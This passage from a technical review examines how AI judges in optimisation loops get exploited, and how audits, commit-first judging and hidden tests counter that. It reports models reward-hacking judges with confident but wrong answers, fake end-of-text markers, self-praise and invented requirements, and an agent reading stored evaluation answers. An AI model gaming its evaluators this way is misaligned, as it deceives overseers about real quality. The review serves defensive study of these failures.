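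Disagreement among experts limits how well any judge can score. Suppose each expert independently picks the better of two reports 70% of the time. Two experts then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), as in the study by Artiles and colleagues, and even a perfect judge would agree with a single expert only 70% of the time. On this assumption, 68% agreement means that GPT-5.5 was right about 95% of the time. But with only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from 54% to 80%. At 54% agreement, the judge would be right only 60% of the time, less often than a single expert.

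The same calculation for *Ideation Arena* puts the limit at about 68%, yet the best judge reached 72.6%. The paper's two agreement figures were probably calculated with different rules for ties or on pairs of unequal difficulty, so they don't show that the judge was better than an expert. Low agreement between experts may also help explain why 11 expert rankings didn't separate Co-Scientist from its rivals.

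### Known biases

Errors that all favour the same feature do the most harm in a loop. Four such biases are worth measuring.

The first is position, which Kim tested by running every match in both orders. Swapping the order changed the verdict in 24% of matches between different versions for financial tables and 30% for the others. Those rates are close to that of the steadiest of the four judges of summaries discussed earlier.

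Length had a smaller effect in *Ideation Arena*. When two proposals came from systems with similar ratings, AI judges picked the longer one in 51 to 62% of their decisive verdicts, depending on the quality being judged. The experts did so 53 to 59% of the time. Longer proposals may contain more useful detail, so preferring them isn't always an error.

Judges may also favour their own style, or AI writing in general. Bao and colleagues had two judges rate the novelty of hypotheses written by AI and by scientists on a scale from 1 to 9. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI-written hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the scientists' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Nothing in the experts' ratings suggested that the AI-written hypotheses were more novel, though they could have been. Those hypotheses came from 26 models, so the result suggests a general preference for AI-written ideas and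 doesn't show whether a judge prefers its own.

A judge can also reward text with no content, such as a confident introduction with no answer after it. A developer can measure this by adding a few empty or off-topic texts to the test. A sound judge should always rank these last.

### Training a better judge

Training can make a judge agree more often with the people whose opinion matters. Bao and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. On new pairs of biology hypotheses, it correctly predicted which one a scientist would rate higher for novelty (69% of the time), chance of being true (67%) and feasibility (62%).

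*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the reasons people give for their choices. Training usually rewards a judge for naming the right winner but doesn't show it which criteria decided the choice. In this method, the same model is both teacher and student. Only the teacher receives a person's written reason for preferring one answer, and training makes the student's word choices more like the teacher's.

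The researchers leave out the 70% of positions in the judge's text where the reason narrows the teacher's choice of words the most. They argue that copying the teacher there mainly teaches set phrases. "Position" in the paper's title refers to these places in the text, so the method doesn't remedy bias towards the first or second answer.

To test how well the judges select responses, the researchers had another model write eight responses to each creative-writing prompt. Each judge picked a winner from the eight in a knockout tournament, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared that winner with a reference response.

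| How the judge learned | Win rate of its chosen responses |
|---|---|
| Reward for the right verdict | 55.6% |
| Written reasons, all positions | 61.2% |
| Written reasons, selected positions | 63.2% |

The written reasons account for most of the improvement. But the test didn't include a random pick or the best of the eight, so we can't calculate recovery. A language model did the final grading, so people might not see the same improvement. For maths, where the main criterion is obvious, the usual training did slightly better on one benchmark (87.4% against 84.2%).

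### A short audit

The following test uses the measures above and needs about 100 tasks.

1. Choose real tasks and have the model that will run in the loop write the usual number of candidates for each. Keep deliberately bad candidates out of the main figures.
2. Find out how good each candidate is without using the judge. Use an answer key or an automatic test where possible. Otherwise, have at least two experts rate the candidates without seeing the judge's verdicts, and record how often they agree.
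3. Run the judge exactly as the loop will, with the same prompt, format, number of votes and rule for ties.
4. Calculate recovery from the averages over all tasks. Don't average each task's own recovery, because the formula divides by almost zero when the candidates are nearly equal. Also compare the judge's picks with the first candidate for each task.
5. Look for consistent errors. Reverse the order of each pair, check whether wrong verdicts tend to favour longer candidates, and add a few empty or off-topic texts. If the candidates include human work, check whether the judge underrates it.
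6. Try at least one other judge or format, choose the one with the highest recovery, and test it again on new tasks. The winner of the first comparison may only have been lucky.

With 100 tasks, the share on which the judge finds the best candidate is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points either way. This sample is large enough to distinguish a judge that finds the best of four candidates half the time from a random pick, but not to separate two similar judges. The margin of error for recovery has to come from resampling whole tasks, because candidates for the same task aren't independent.

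If the margin of error for recovery includes zero, the audit gives no good reason to build on the judge's choices. If the judge passes, it still needs another audit on the closer candidates of later rounds.

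## When the rating rises and quality does not

An audit tests a judge on candidates that nobody has yet optimised. Once an optimisation loop builds on the judge's choices, the candidates drift towards whatever the judge accepts. Some of that drift may be real improvement. The rest is judge exploitation, in which ratings rise because of the judge's errors and not because the candidates are better. Telling the two apart requires a held-out check, a test of true quality that neither the judge nor the optimising process has access to.

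### Early evidence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with reward models, networks that give each answer a single score. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model instead. It labelled the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model, by best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the large one.

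The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the true gain R followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model normally writes, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. If the best N were eight, for example, picking the top answer out of about 335 would be no better than picking at random. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

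Gao and colleagues show that quality always improves along with the rating when the reward model's error is independent of quality and both follow bell curves. If quality falls, the errors must therefore have some other pattern, such as being worst among the answers the model scores highest.

Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but the gains from adding data come slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, doubling the gain achievable with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion.

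Ratings can also diverge from quality without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 acted as both writer and judge of college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the writer revised it. The judge's scores rose and stayed high, but scores from human graders using the same criteria fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept improving.

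A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay without the earlier drafts and comments gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the writer and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Much of the inflation therefore came from the shared conversation, which suggests showing the judge each draft without that history. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and human graders found that its later drafts did improve.

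### More convincing, but no more correct

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether a model that trains on its own verdicts gets better or only learns to get its answers accepted. The main task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with whole-number answers that a program can check. Zhou used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and switched off its step-by-step reasoning. This kept its accuracy near 20%, so the judge had plenty of wrong answers to catch.

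The same model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and then judged them, accepting or rejecting each one without an answer key. Zhou then trained the model by DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. As a held-out check, a program compared the final answers with the answer key, and its results were not used in judging or training.

On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. Anyone looking only at the pass rate would have concluded that the model was now nearly always right. In a longer version with five rounds of training, the pass rate held at about 0.9 and accuracy still did not improve.

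DPO itself might have caused the inflation, so Zhou repeated the training with the answer key instead of the judge. Accuracy then rose by three percentage points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy changed by less than one point. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts.

Zhou also gave the original, untrained judge the model's wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, although the number of wrong answers had barely changed. The wrong answers it accepted had become shorter on average, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic. Penalising long answers, a common remedy for judge bias, would not have caught them.

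### Where the gap comes from, and how large it can get

The gap depends on how often the model is right and on two error rates of the judge. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. If a is the model's accuracy, then

pass rate = a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap between the pass rate and the truth:

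gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR

Before training, accuracy was 0.209, the false-positive rate 0.651 and the false-negative rate about 0.036, so the gap was

0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.51

In the run where training had the smallest effect, these figures became about 0.202, 0.906 and 0.035:

0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 ≈ 0.72

The average gap over the three runs was 0.735. About two thirds of it existed before training, because this judge already accepted most wrong answers. A stricter judge, Qwen3-8B, was no more robust. It accepted only 44% of its own wrong answers at the start but 93% after training.

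The false-positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. The gap reaches this limit when a judge accepts every answer and so reports 100%. The limit follows from arithmetic and holds for any judge. The experiments show how close training comes to it.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
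| Qwen3-4B, maths, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, maths, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, maths, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The limits in the table use accuracy before training, which works because training left accuracy almost unchanged. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the pass rate stayed below the true accuracy, and Zhou found no exploitation.

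A small gap doesn't prove that the judge is sound. With reasoning on, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but few answers were wrong. If the same loop used harder problems, accuracy would fall and the gap could widen with no change in the judge.

Exploitation also varied between models and runs. It was weaker when Llama 3.1 8B was both writer and judge, because it accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers to begin with. With Gemma 3 12B in both roles, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. A single run without exploitation is therefore poor evidence that a set-up is safe.

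Chance may matter because training can only reinforce errors that the model happens to make. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tracked 462 patterns of answer during training against language-model judges and recorded 14 cases of exploitation. A case counted if the share of all outputs that were wrong answers of one pattern and accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. To test the method, the researchers built a judge that accepted any answer without the usual box around it. Exploitation began at step 150 of training, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. A model not primed with the patterns produced them only five times in 76,800 attempts, and no exploitation followed.

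Even when a model starts out fairly accurate, its reward can keep rising after its accuracy begins to fall. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, its accuracy rose from about 65% to a peak of about 73%, then declined while the reward kept rising. Because the reward rose both before and after the peak, nobody could have known when to stop training without an answer key.

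An answer from late in that training shows what the judge was rewarding. The problem is to count the orders in which a secretary could type the letters left after lunch, when nine letters arrive during the day and each goes on top of the pile. The model answers 128, assuming that the ninth letter is always typed first after lunch. That letter may arrive later or already be typed, and the right answer is 704. The judge accepted the solution, in which the model repeatedly claims to be correct, at one point writing "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win."

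### Errors that fool other judges

If a model had only learned one judge's quirks, another judge would catch its errors. Zhou gave the 4B model's wrong answers to judges not used in its training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
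| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge became easier to fool, including models from other companies and a model more than three times as large. On 117 questions, the model switched from an answer that none of the panel's three judges accepted to a wrong answer that all three accepted.

The panel in the last row passes an answer only if all three judges do, which is the strictest way to combine their votes. It still passed 55% of the wrong answers, hardly fewer than Llama alone. These figures come from the run with the mildest effect, and the panel's average over three runs was 65%. Shared errors explain only part of the failure, because each judge had become so lenient that the panel would have passed 47% (0.91 × 0.92 × 0.57) even if their errors had been independent.

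Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three members accepted from 41% to 73%, measured on a smaller set of 128 questions. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after. The trained model's accuracy did not change.

Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. As training makes wrong answers more plausible, every judge becomes more likely to accept them. Zhou proves that if the judges share a single signal of plausibility, voting cannot help under any rule where an extra vote for an answer never counts against it. Real judges differ in more than one way, as Llama's smaller rise shows. The proof also doesn't cover a judge that checks answers by another method, such as running code.

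### Selection and rewriting without training

Best-of-N selection can produce the same gap without changing the model. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself, with unit tests as the held-out check. With a single candidate, the judge approved about 47% of programs and 27% passed the tests. When the judge chose from all 16, it approved about 88% of its choices, but only 29% passed. Having more candidates raised the chance that the judge would approve at least one, but barely improved the code it chose.

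A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, reduced the gap at 16 candidates from 59 to 38 points. Prompt wording mattered even more for Llama 3.1 8B. On the same programs, its approval rate was 11 points below the true pass rate with a strict prompt and 72 points above it with a lenient one. A developer who compares results from different judge prompts could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a change in quality.

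A single edit can exploit a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a catalogue of failures in self-improving agents, describes a change that matched the judge's phrasing without adding substance. The agent's pass rate on reasoning quality rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit broke no rule, so a filter for forbidden behaviour would have missed it.

The same work reports two failures in the checking itself. In one, an agent with access to files found stored results from earlier evaluations and read the expected answers. In the other, the developers tuned a judge on 15 directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time, but it matched them only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories. A held-out check is useful only if the agent can't reach it and nobody has tuned the judge on the same cases.

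### Making the judge answer first

Telling a judge to be more careful did little in Zhou's experiment. Under one prompt, the judge was told to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers.

Zhou then required the same judge, with the candidate still in view, to write down its own final answer before comparing the two. The judge could accept the candidate only if the answers matched. This method, called commit-first judging, cut the false-positive rate from 0.719 to 0.012. The test had only 128 questions, so at 0.012 the judge accepted about one wrong answer. But the rate was the same when the judge solved all 1,319 test questions without seeing the candidates, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

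The method works because a wrong candidate can pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. The false-positive rate can't exceed the judge's own error rate on those questions, which was about 7%, and the actual rate was lower because two wrong answers to the same sum usually differ. The careful prompt's false-positive rate of 71.9% is about ten times that limit, which means the candidate's answer was influencing the judge's supposedly independent solution.

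Zhou also trained a model on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer. Over three runs, that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method removed the false appearance of progress, but accuracy stayed roughly flat.

Making the judge commit to its own solution first helps only if the judge can solve the task. In the coding test, this step cut the gap at 16 candidates from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. The method also needs answers that can match exactly or almost exactly, so it cannot be used directly on essays or research plans.

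The maths experiment is an unusually easy case, because the judge could solve over 90% of the questions, while the writer, with its reasoning off, got 20% right. With a gap that large, in practice one would use the judge's answers. The result is better evidence about why judges fail than about how much commit-first judging would help when the writer and judge are equally able.

### Hypotheses tuned to a judge's ratings

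Research ideas are harder to check than arithmetic. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, avoided this problem by using hypotheses about experiments that other researchers had already run in full. They used two sets of tables: NAS-Bench-201, which gives the accuracy of 15,625 small neural-network designs on three image datasets, and HPOBench, which covers 30,000 combinations of training settings.

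Each hypothesis says that a change to a design or setting helps more, or less, when some condition holds. A program can calculate from the tables whether it is true. For the network designs, a hypothesis counts as true only if the effect is in the stated direction and at least two percentage points on all three datasets. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses, 198 are true, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

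Yang and Shi then had Claude Opus 5.5 improve a procedure for generating hypotheses. Over three rounds of three versions each, it edited the prompts, the roles that the model played and the rule for choosing claims. The score to maximise was an Opus judge's rating of novelty and quality, each from 1 to 10. Yang and Shi compared the tuned procedure with a plain request over 24 runs, with each producing ten hypotheses per run.

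| Tables and model writing the claims | True, plain request | True, tuned procedure | Judge's total rating (maximum 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network designs, Sonnet 5.5 | 79% | 43% | Not rated in this test |
| Network designs, Opus 5.5 | 87% | 28% | 8.25 → 8.88 |
| Network designs, GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 26% | 8.04 → 8.63 |
| Training settings, Sonnet 5.5 | 82% | 43% | 8.12 → 9.17 |
| Training settings, Opus 5.5 | 90% | 42% | 8.17 → 9.96 |
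| Training settings, GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 35% | 8.33 → 8.63 |

The share of true claims fell by 46 to 68%, while the judge's rating rose wherever Yang and Shi measured it. All six rows use the same procedure, which came from one optimiser run with Sonnet on the network designs. They show that the procedure's effects carried over to other models and another task, but not how often tuning to a judge does this much damage.

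The procedure banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious", and those were the kinds most often true. An earlier test had found that the judge gave higher novelty ratings to claims that other models thought unlikely. Unlikely claims are usually true less often, so part of the loss came from asking for novelty and would have occurred even with a perfect judge of novelty. But that can't be the whole explanation, because on the training settings, the one kind of claim the procedure still allowed was true 35 to 43% of the time, compared with 80 to 96% when the same kind came from a plain request.

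A second judge, GPT-6 Astra, was less favourable. It rated the tuned hypotheses higher for novelty but lower for quality in all six comparisons, and its total score rose by at most 0.33 points. Unlike the panel in Zhou's experiment, this judge did give a warning, but it was visible only in the separate quality rating, not in the combined score.

Selection worked better when the optimiser's score depended on truth. In another run, Yang and Shi rewarded claims that were true and that other models had doubted. The resulting procedure drafts 30 claims and, in a second call, keeps ten that the model thinks are probably true but expects other models to doubt. With Sonnet on the network designs, 83% of the chosen claims were true, compared with 79% for a plain request and about 75% for a random ten from the same drafts.

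The main aim was to find true claims that other models rated unlikely. A panel of models estimated the probability of each claim, and Yang and Shi adjusted the estimates to match how often such claims are true. A true claim that the panel put at 30% earned 0.7 points, and a false one lost 0.3. The selection step raised the total by 1.77 points per run of ten claims. Choosing the ten claims most likely to be true gave almost the same accuracy (82%) but none of this gain.

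The result held in fresh runs, though it rests on few claims. Removing the ten that contributed most left a gain of only 0.07 over the original plain requests. The largest contribution came from avoiding a popular claim that goes the right way on all three datasets but reaches only 1.93 of the required two points on one. Sonnet also did not clearly follow its rule. When Yang and Shi asked it separately, it rated only 27% of the claims it had chosen as at least 55% likely, compared with 45% of those it had left out. The step led to better choices of claims in this test, but nobody yet knows why, and Yang and Shi confirmed the improvement for only one model on one set of tables.

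### What changes when the judge compares pairs

Most of this evidence comes from judges that score one output, or one set of outputs, at a time. The judges in the studies by Pan, Zhou and Kenton scored single answers or essays, and Yang and Shi's judge rated single sets of hypotheses. Gao and colleagues trained their reward models on pairs, but the models scored each answer separately. A tournament judge compares outputs with each other, so these results may not carry over.

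Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested pairwise judges directly in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of human preferences and trained smaller judges to copy its verdicts. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, with the same win-rate reward as Pref-GRPO.

One small judge, which named the winner immediately, agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of ordinary pairs. Training against it still led to what the researchers call severe reward hacking, in which the training judge rates outputs highly but gpt-oss-120b rates them poorly. So neither comparing pairs nor high agreement on ordinary outputs prevented exploitation.

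A second judge reasoned before giving its verdict and agreed on 94.8% of pairs. The model trained against it did very well with gpt-oss-120b too. It also scored 90.8% for creative writing on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's outputs with those of a fixed rival. OpenAI's much stronger o3 scored 92.4%. But Liu and colleagues read the trained model's outputs and found that they were winning by tricks: false end-of-text markers, repeated praise of their own quality, and extra requirements that the user had never stated.

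The invented requirements are particularly effective in a comparison because the output meets them, its rival doesn't, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as part of the user's request. A candidate can win by making the other one look worse. The tricks also worked on the model that stood in for human preferences, so a stronger language model can't replace a held-out check.

Comparisons may be easier to manipulate than scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested features that appeal to a judge without improving the answer. Adding them reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but changed only 9% of the scores given to answers separately. Part of the difference may be that a slight advantage can change the winner between two close answers without changing a score on a coarse scale. Those reversals still do harm in a tournament, because its results depend on who wins each comparison.

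Exploitation is also harder to notice in a tournament, where the average win rate stays at 50% whatever happens. Newer candidates that exploit the judge will overtake older ones in the pool, and their ratings will rise just as they would if the work were better.

Zhou's figures allow a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose a judge picks the winner of a match by accepting or rejecting each answer separately, and tosses a coin if it treats both alike. Its chance of preferring a right answer to a wrong one is then

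q = ½ + (1 − FNR − FPR)/2

The Qwen3-4B judge's chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one falls from 66% before training to 53% after. If each candidate has a 20% chance of being right, a knockout among eight would yield a right answer 38% of the time before training and 23% after. The tournament would still produce a clear winner after training, but that winner would hardly be better than a candidate picked at random. A judge that compares the answers directly might do better than this estimate, or worse if the model has learned to write answers that discredit the others.

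## Stopping the loop from exploiting its judge

The first precaution is to prevent the loop from accessing the answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an agent that found stored results from earlier evaluations scored 100% on 47 contract-review cases. After the developers removed the files and the agent's tools, it scored 68.1%.

A faulty case exposed the cheating because its answer key treated an ordinary full stop as a serious breach of contract, which no honest reading would produce. The developers now plant such "canary" cases on purpose and investigate whenever an agent passes one. Wahi points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) that an agent could still escape notice by copying only some of the answers.

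A builder can also estimate which of a judge's errors training will exploit first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* multiplies how often the model writes a certain kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose the model writes 256 answers per training step. If 2% of them are just a stock opening phrase and the judge accepts 60% of those, training rewards about three per step. If 0.5% are just a single bracket and the judge accepts 95% of those, training rewards about one per step. The opening phrase is the greater danger, even though the judge rejects it more often.

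In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, training first exploited the kind of answer with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right kind in only six. In four more runs, the researchers blocked one kind of bad answer by rule, but training exploited a different kind each time. The product correctly predicted the next kind in three of those four runs. The model was small, and the researchers had planted the bad answers in its earlier training.

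### Mechanical checks with the last word

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* draws on months of running loops in which one language model rewrites another's prompt, mostly for contract review. It reports eleven faults in the evaluation, though its catalogue has twelve entries.

| Class | Faults |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | Leniency towards tidy work; ranking cosmetic errors above serious ones; failing sound reasoning because of its wording; giving a score before the reasons |
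| Test software and metrics | Default scores that hide a broken prompt; crashes on correct answers in a new format; rejecting correct quotations that leave out some text |
| Reference answers | Labels reversed by a data error; impossible test cases |
| Exploitation | Reading stored answers; copying the judge's favourite phrases; tuning a judge to a small sample |

A better judge would not have prevented some of these failures. In one early run, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote text that the test software couldn't read, so the software gave every item a default score of 3 out of 5. Those default scores were slightly closer to the reference scores than the original judge's were, so the system promoted the broken prompt. In another case, a data error had marked a correct finding about missing tax clauses as wrong, so the optimiser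 deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

The developers' remedy is to let programs overrule the language model that reviews each change. The programs check a proposed change before the reviewer sees it. It can normally make at most two edits and add at most one example. It must not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and the new prompt must still produce output in the agreed format. A change that fails any check is rejected, and the reviewer can still reject one that passes. If the reviewer approves the change, the system runs the tests again and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

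In about 50 rounds, the developers logged 13 rejections and reversals. In six of these, the reviewer had approved a change that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Another was the placeholder prompt, which the paper says a person caught only after the system had promoted it. The developers didn't run a loop without the checks for comparison, so we can't tell how much the checks improved the final prompts. Such checks also catch only the faults their designers thought of.

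Four rounds of rewriting the scoring guide did not increase the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores. Having the judge write its reasons before its score then raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

### A judge that praised the fault

Tests are a mechanical check too, but a program can pass them all and still be wrong. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested this by running an ordinary loop on four small programming tasks. In each round, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs. Half of each program's score came from tests visible to the loop, and half came from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the code using the recommended settings of a popular evaluation package. The best two programs served as models for the next eight. The loop produced 96 programs over 12 rounds. Held-out tests measured whether each program was correct, and the loop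 never received those results.

One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the held-out tests. By the last round, the average score was about 0.97, but the programs passed only two thirds of the held-out tests.

The fault was in a single line. The program sorts the intervals and merges each one into the previous one if

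`current_start <= last_end + 1`

The "+ 1" shouldn't be there. The table shows what it does to two inputs.

| Input | Correct condition | Faulty condition |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 3) | 2 ≤ 2 is true, so merge into (1, 3) | 2 ≤ 3 is true, so merge into (1, 3) |
| (1, 2), (3, 4) | 3 ≤ 2 is false, so keep both | 3 ≤ 3 is true, so merge into (1, 4) |

The intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4) don't touch, since 2.5 lies between them, but the faulty program merges them. No visible test included a case like this, so the correct and faulty programs both passed. The judge found the line that merges them, cited this pair as an example, and still gave full marks because the code "correctly handles touching intervals". A stricter setting that turns the judge's score into a pass or fail didn't prevent the problem in the one run that used it.

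### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Gozel then switched to commit-first judging. On interval merging, the number of faulty programs with high scores fell to 0 of 96 in both runs, and all the final programs were correct.

Commit-first judging made matters worse on another task, reading durations from text. In two runs with the usual settings, 37 and 41 of the 96 programs scored well but failed the held-out tests, though both runs had recovered by the last round. With commit-first judging, the numbers rose to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly written durations that it should have rejected. In one run, the final programs had the same held-out score as the judge's solution, 0.667, but scored 0.99 in the loop. The other run ended with a held-out score of 0.958, so the loop can still produce good programs when the judge's solution is wrong.

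The two remaining tasks showed no exploitation under either method, because Sonnet wrote correct programs from the start.

A cheap check helps explain these results. Gozel asked each judge to solve every task three times and ran the solutions through the held-out tests. This cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Task | Opus solved | Haiku solved | Faulty programs with high scores, Opus, usual settings | Opus, commit-first |
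|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval merging | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

Haiku was also much harder to fool on interval merging. With the usual settings, only 4 of 96 programs scored well but failed, though this was a single run. So a larger judge is not always safer for a given task.

Gozel concludes that the test predicts where commit-first judging will work. Its result for durations was a clear warning. For interval merging, though, a judge that solves the task one time in three is unreliable. If that were its true rate, it would start both runs with a correct solution only one time in nine. It makes more sense to check the exact solution the judge will use before a run, since every score in the loop will depend on it.

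Gozel also audited 27 default judge settings in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. Commit-first judging makes sense for 24 of them, but none uses it. Nine tell the judge to work through the problem while it can see the candidate answer, which did little to stop wrong answers in Zhou's experiment. All nine come from one prompt, and a copied typo shows how it spread. Another 13 give the judge a reference answer but still leave the verdict to it.

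The experiment was small, with four tasks, one program-writing model and two runs of the main comparisons. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges. Still, others can recalculate the held-out scores from the released tests and run records.

### Calibrating a judge and then freezing it

A judge that can't solve the task may still learn to recognise a good attempt from examples with known scores. In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) tried this in a simulated online shop, where an agent has to buy a product that matches a request. Their judge is a program that extracts facts from the record of a purchase, asks a language model for an assessment and adjusts the score. Over 20 rounds, another model rewrote this program to better predict the known scores of clothing purchases. They then froze the judge for the next stage.

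In that stage, a model rewrote the shopping agent's program over 40 rounds, using requests for other goods, such as garden and beauty products. It had access to the judge's scores and comments but never the true scores. The researchers then tested the final programs on 500 new requests, and repeated the whole process five times from a basic starting program.

| What guided the rewriting | Average true score | Fully correct purchases |
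|---|---|---|
| The rewriting model's own scores | 0.626 | 24.8% |
| A judge with fixed criteria | 0.701 | 37.2% |
| The calibrated, frozen judge | 0.792 | 50.6% |

The frozen judge's scores also stayed close to the true scores. On the requests used during rewriting, it gave the final programs an average of 0.75, slightly below their true score of 0.78. The rewriting model gave its own final programs 0.78, but their true score was 0.61.

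Most of the benefit came from better feedback during the loop. Choosing the best of the programs written under the fixed-criteria judge would have closed only about a tenth of the gap. In one example, an agent bought a rug that matched the request in everything but size, for a true score of 0.83. The fixed-criteria judge gave it 0.32 and wrongly listed the price as a problem, while the calibrated judge gave it 0.83 and listed only the size.

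The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a separate series of five runs with the same data and number of rounds, programs guided by a calibrated judge averaged 0.687 on new requests, slightly below the fixed-criteria judge's result in the main experiment. The calibrated judge also scored complete failures too high, at 0.30 to 0.40 on average, compared with 0.15 from the other judge. Such failures were rare here, but a longer search could end up exploiting the inflated scores.

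Teng and colleagues also had agents push a T-shaped block onto a target. The judge worked out the exact scoring rule from the visible positions, so it made no errors. Agents guided by it covered 77% of the target, compared with 62% under fixed criteria. In both tests, the definition of success stayed the same from calibration to use. Nobody has tested whether a frozen judge still helps when the scoring rule changes.

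### Letting hidden tests decide

A held-out check does little good if the loop keeps whatever its own judge prefers. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) use the hidden check to make the final decision in loops that train robot arms and driving systems. They fix the hidden tests before each round and reveal nothing about them to the part of the loop that makes improvements. The old and new versions then run on the same randomly drawn hidden cases. After each case, a program updates a 95% confidence interval for the average difference between the versions, which stays valid however often it is checked. The new version replaces the old one only if the whole interval is above zero. If the result is still unclear when the testing budget runs out, the old version stays.

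On 76 pairs of driving systems with known differences, the test accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of the 59 changes for the worse. When the loop's own learned judge decided instead, it kept a worse driving system in each of three runs.

The hidden cases also have to differ from those the loop practises on. In one set of runs, a judge with no errors on the loop's driving scenes would still have kept 8 of 15 new versions that drove worse in an unfamiliar city. In language tasks, too, a perfect answer key can't reveal this problem if it covers only the questions the loop has been using.

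A cautious test can also block real improvements. In a driving loop that really was improving, every large first step passed the hidden test, but none of the smaller steps that followed did. The score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 with this test, compared with 0.649 under the loop's own judge and 0.689 when Huang and colleagues used true scores on the loop's own scenes.

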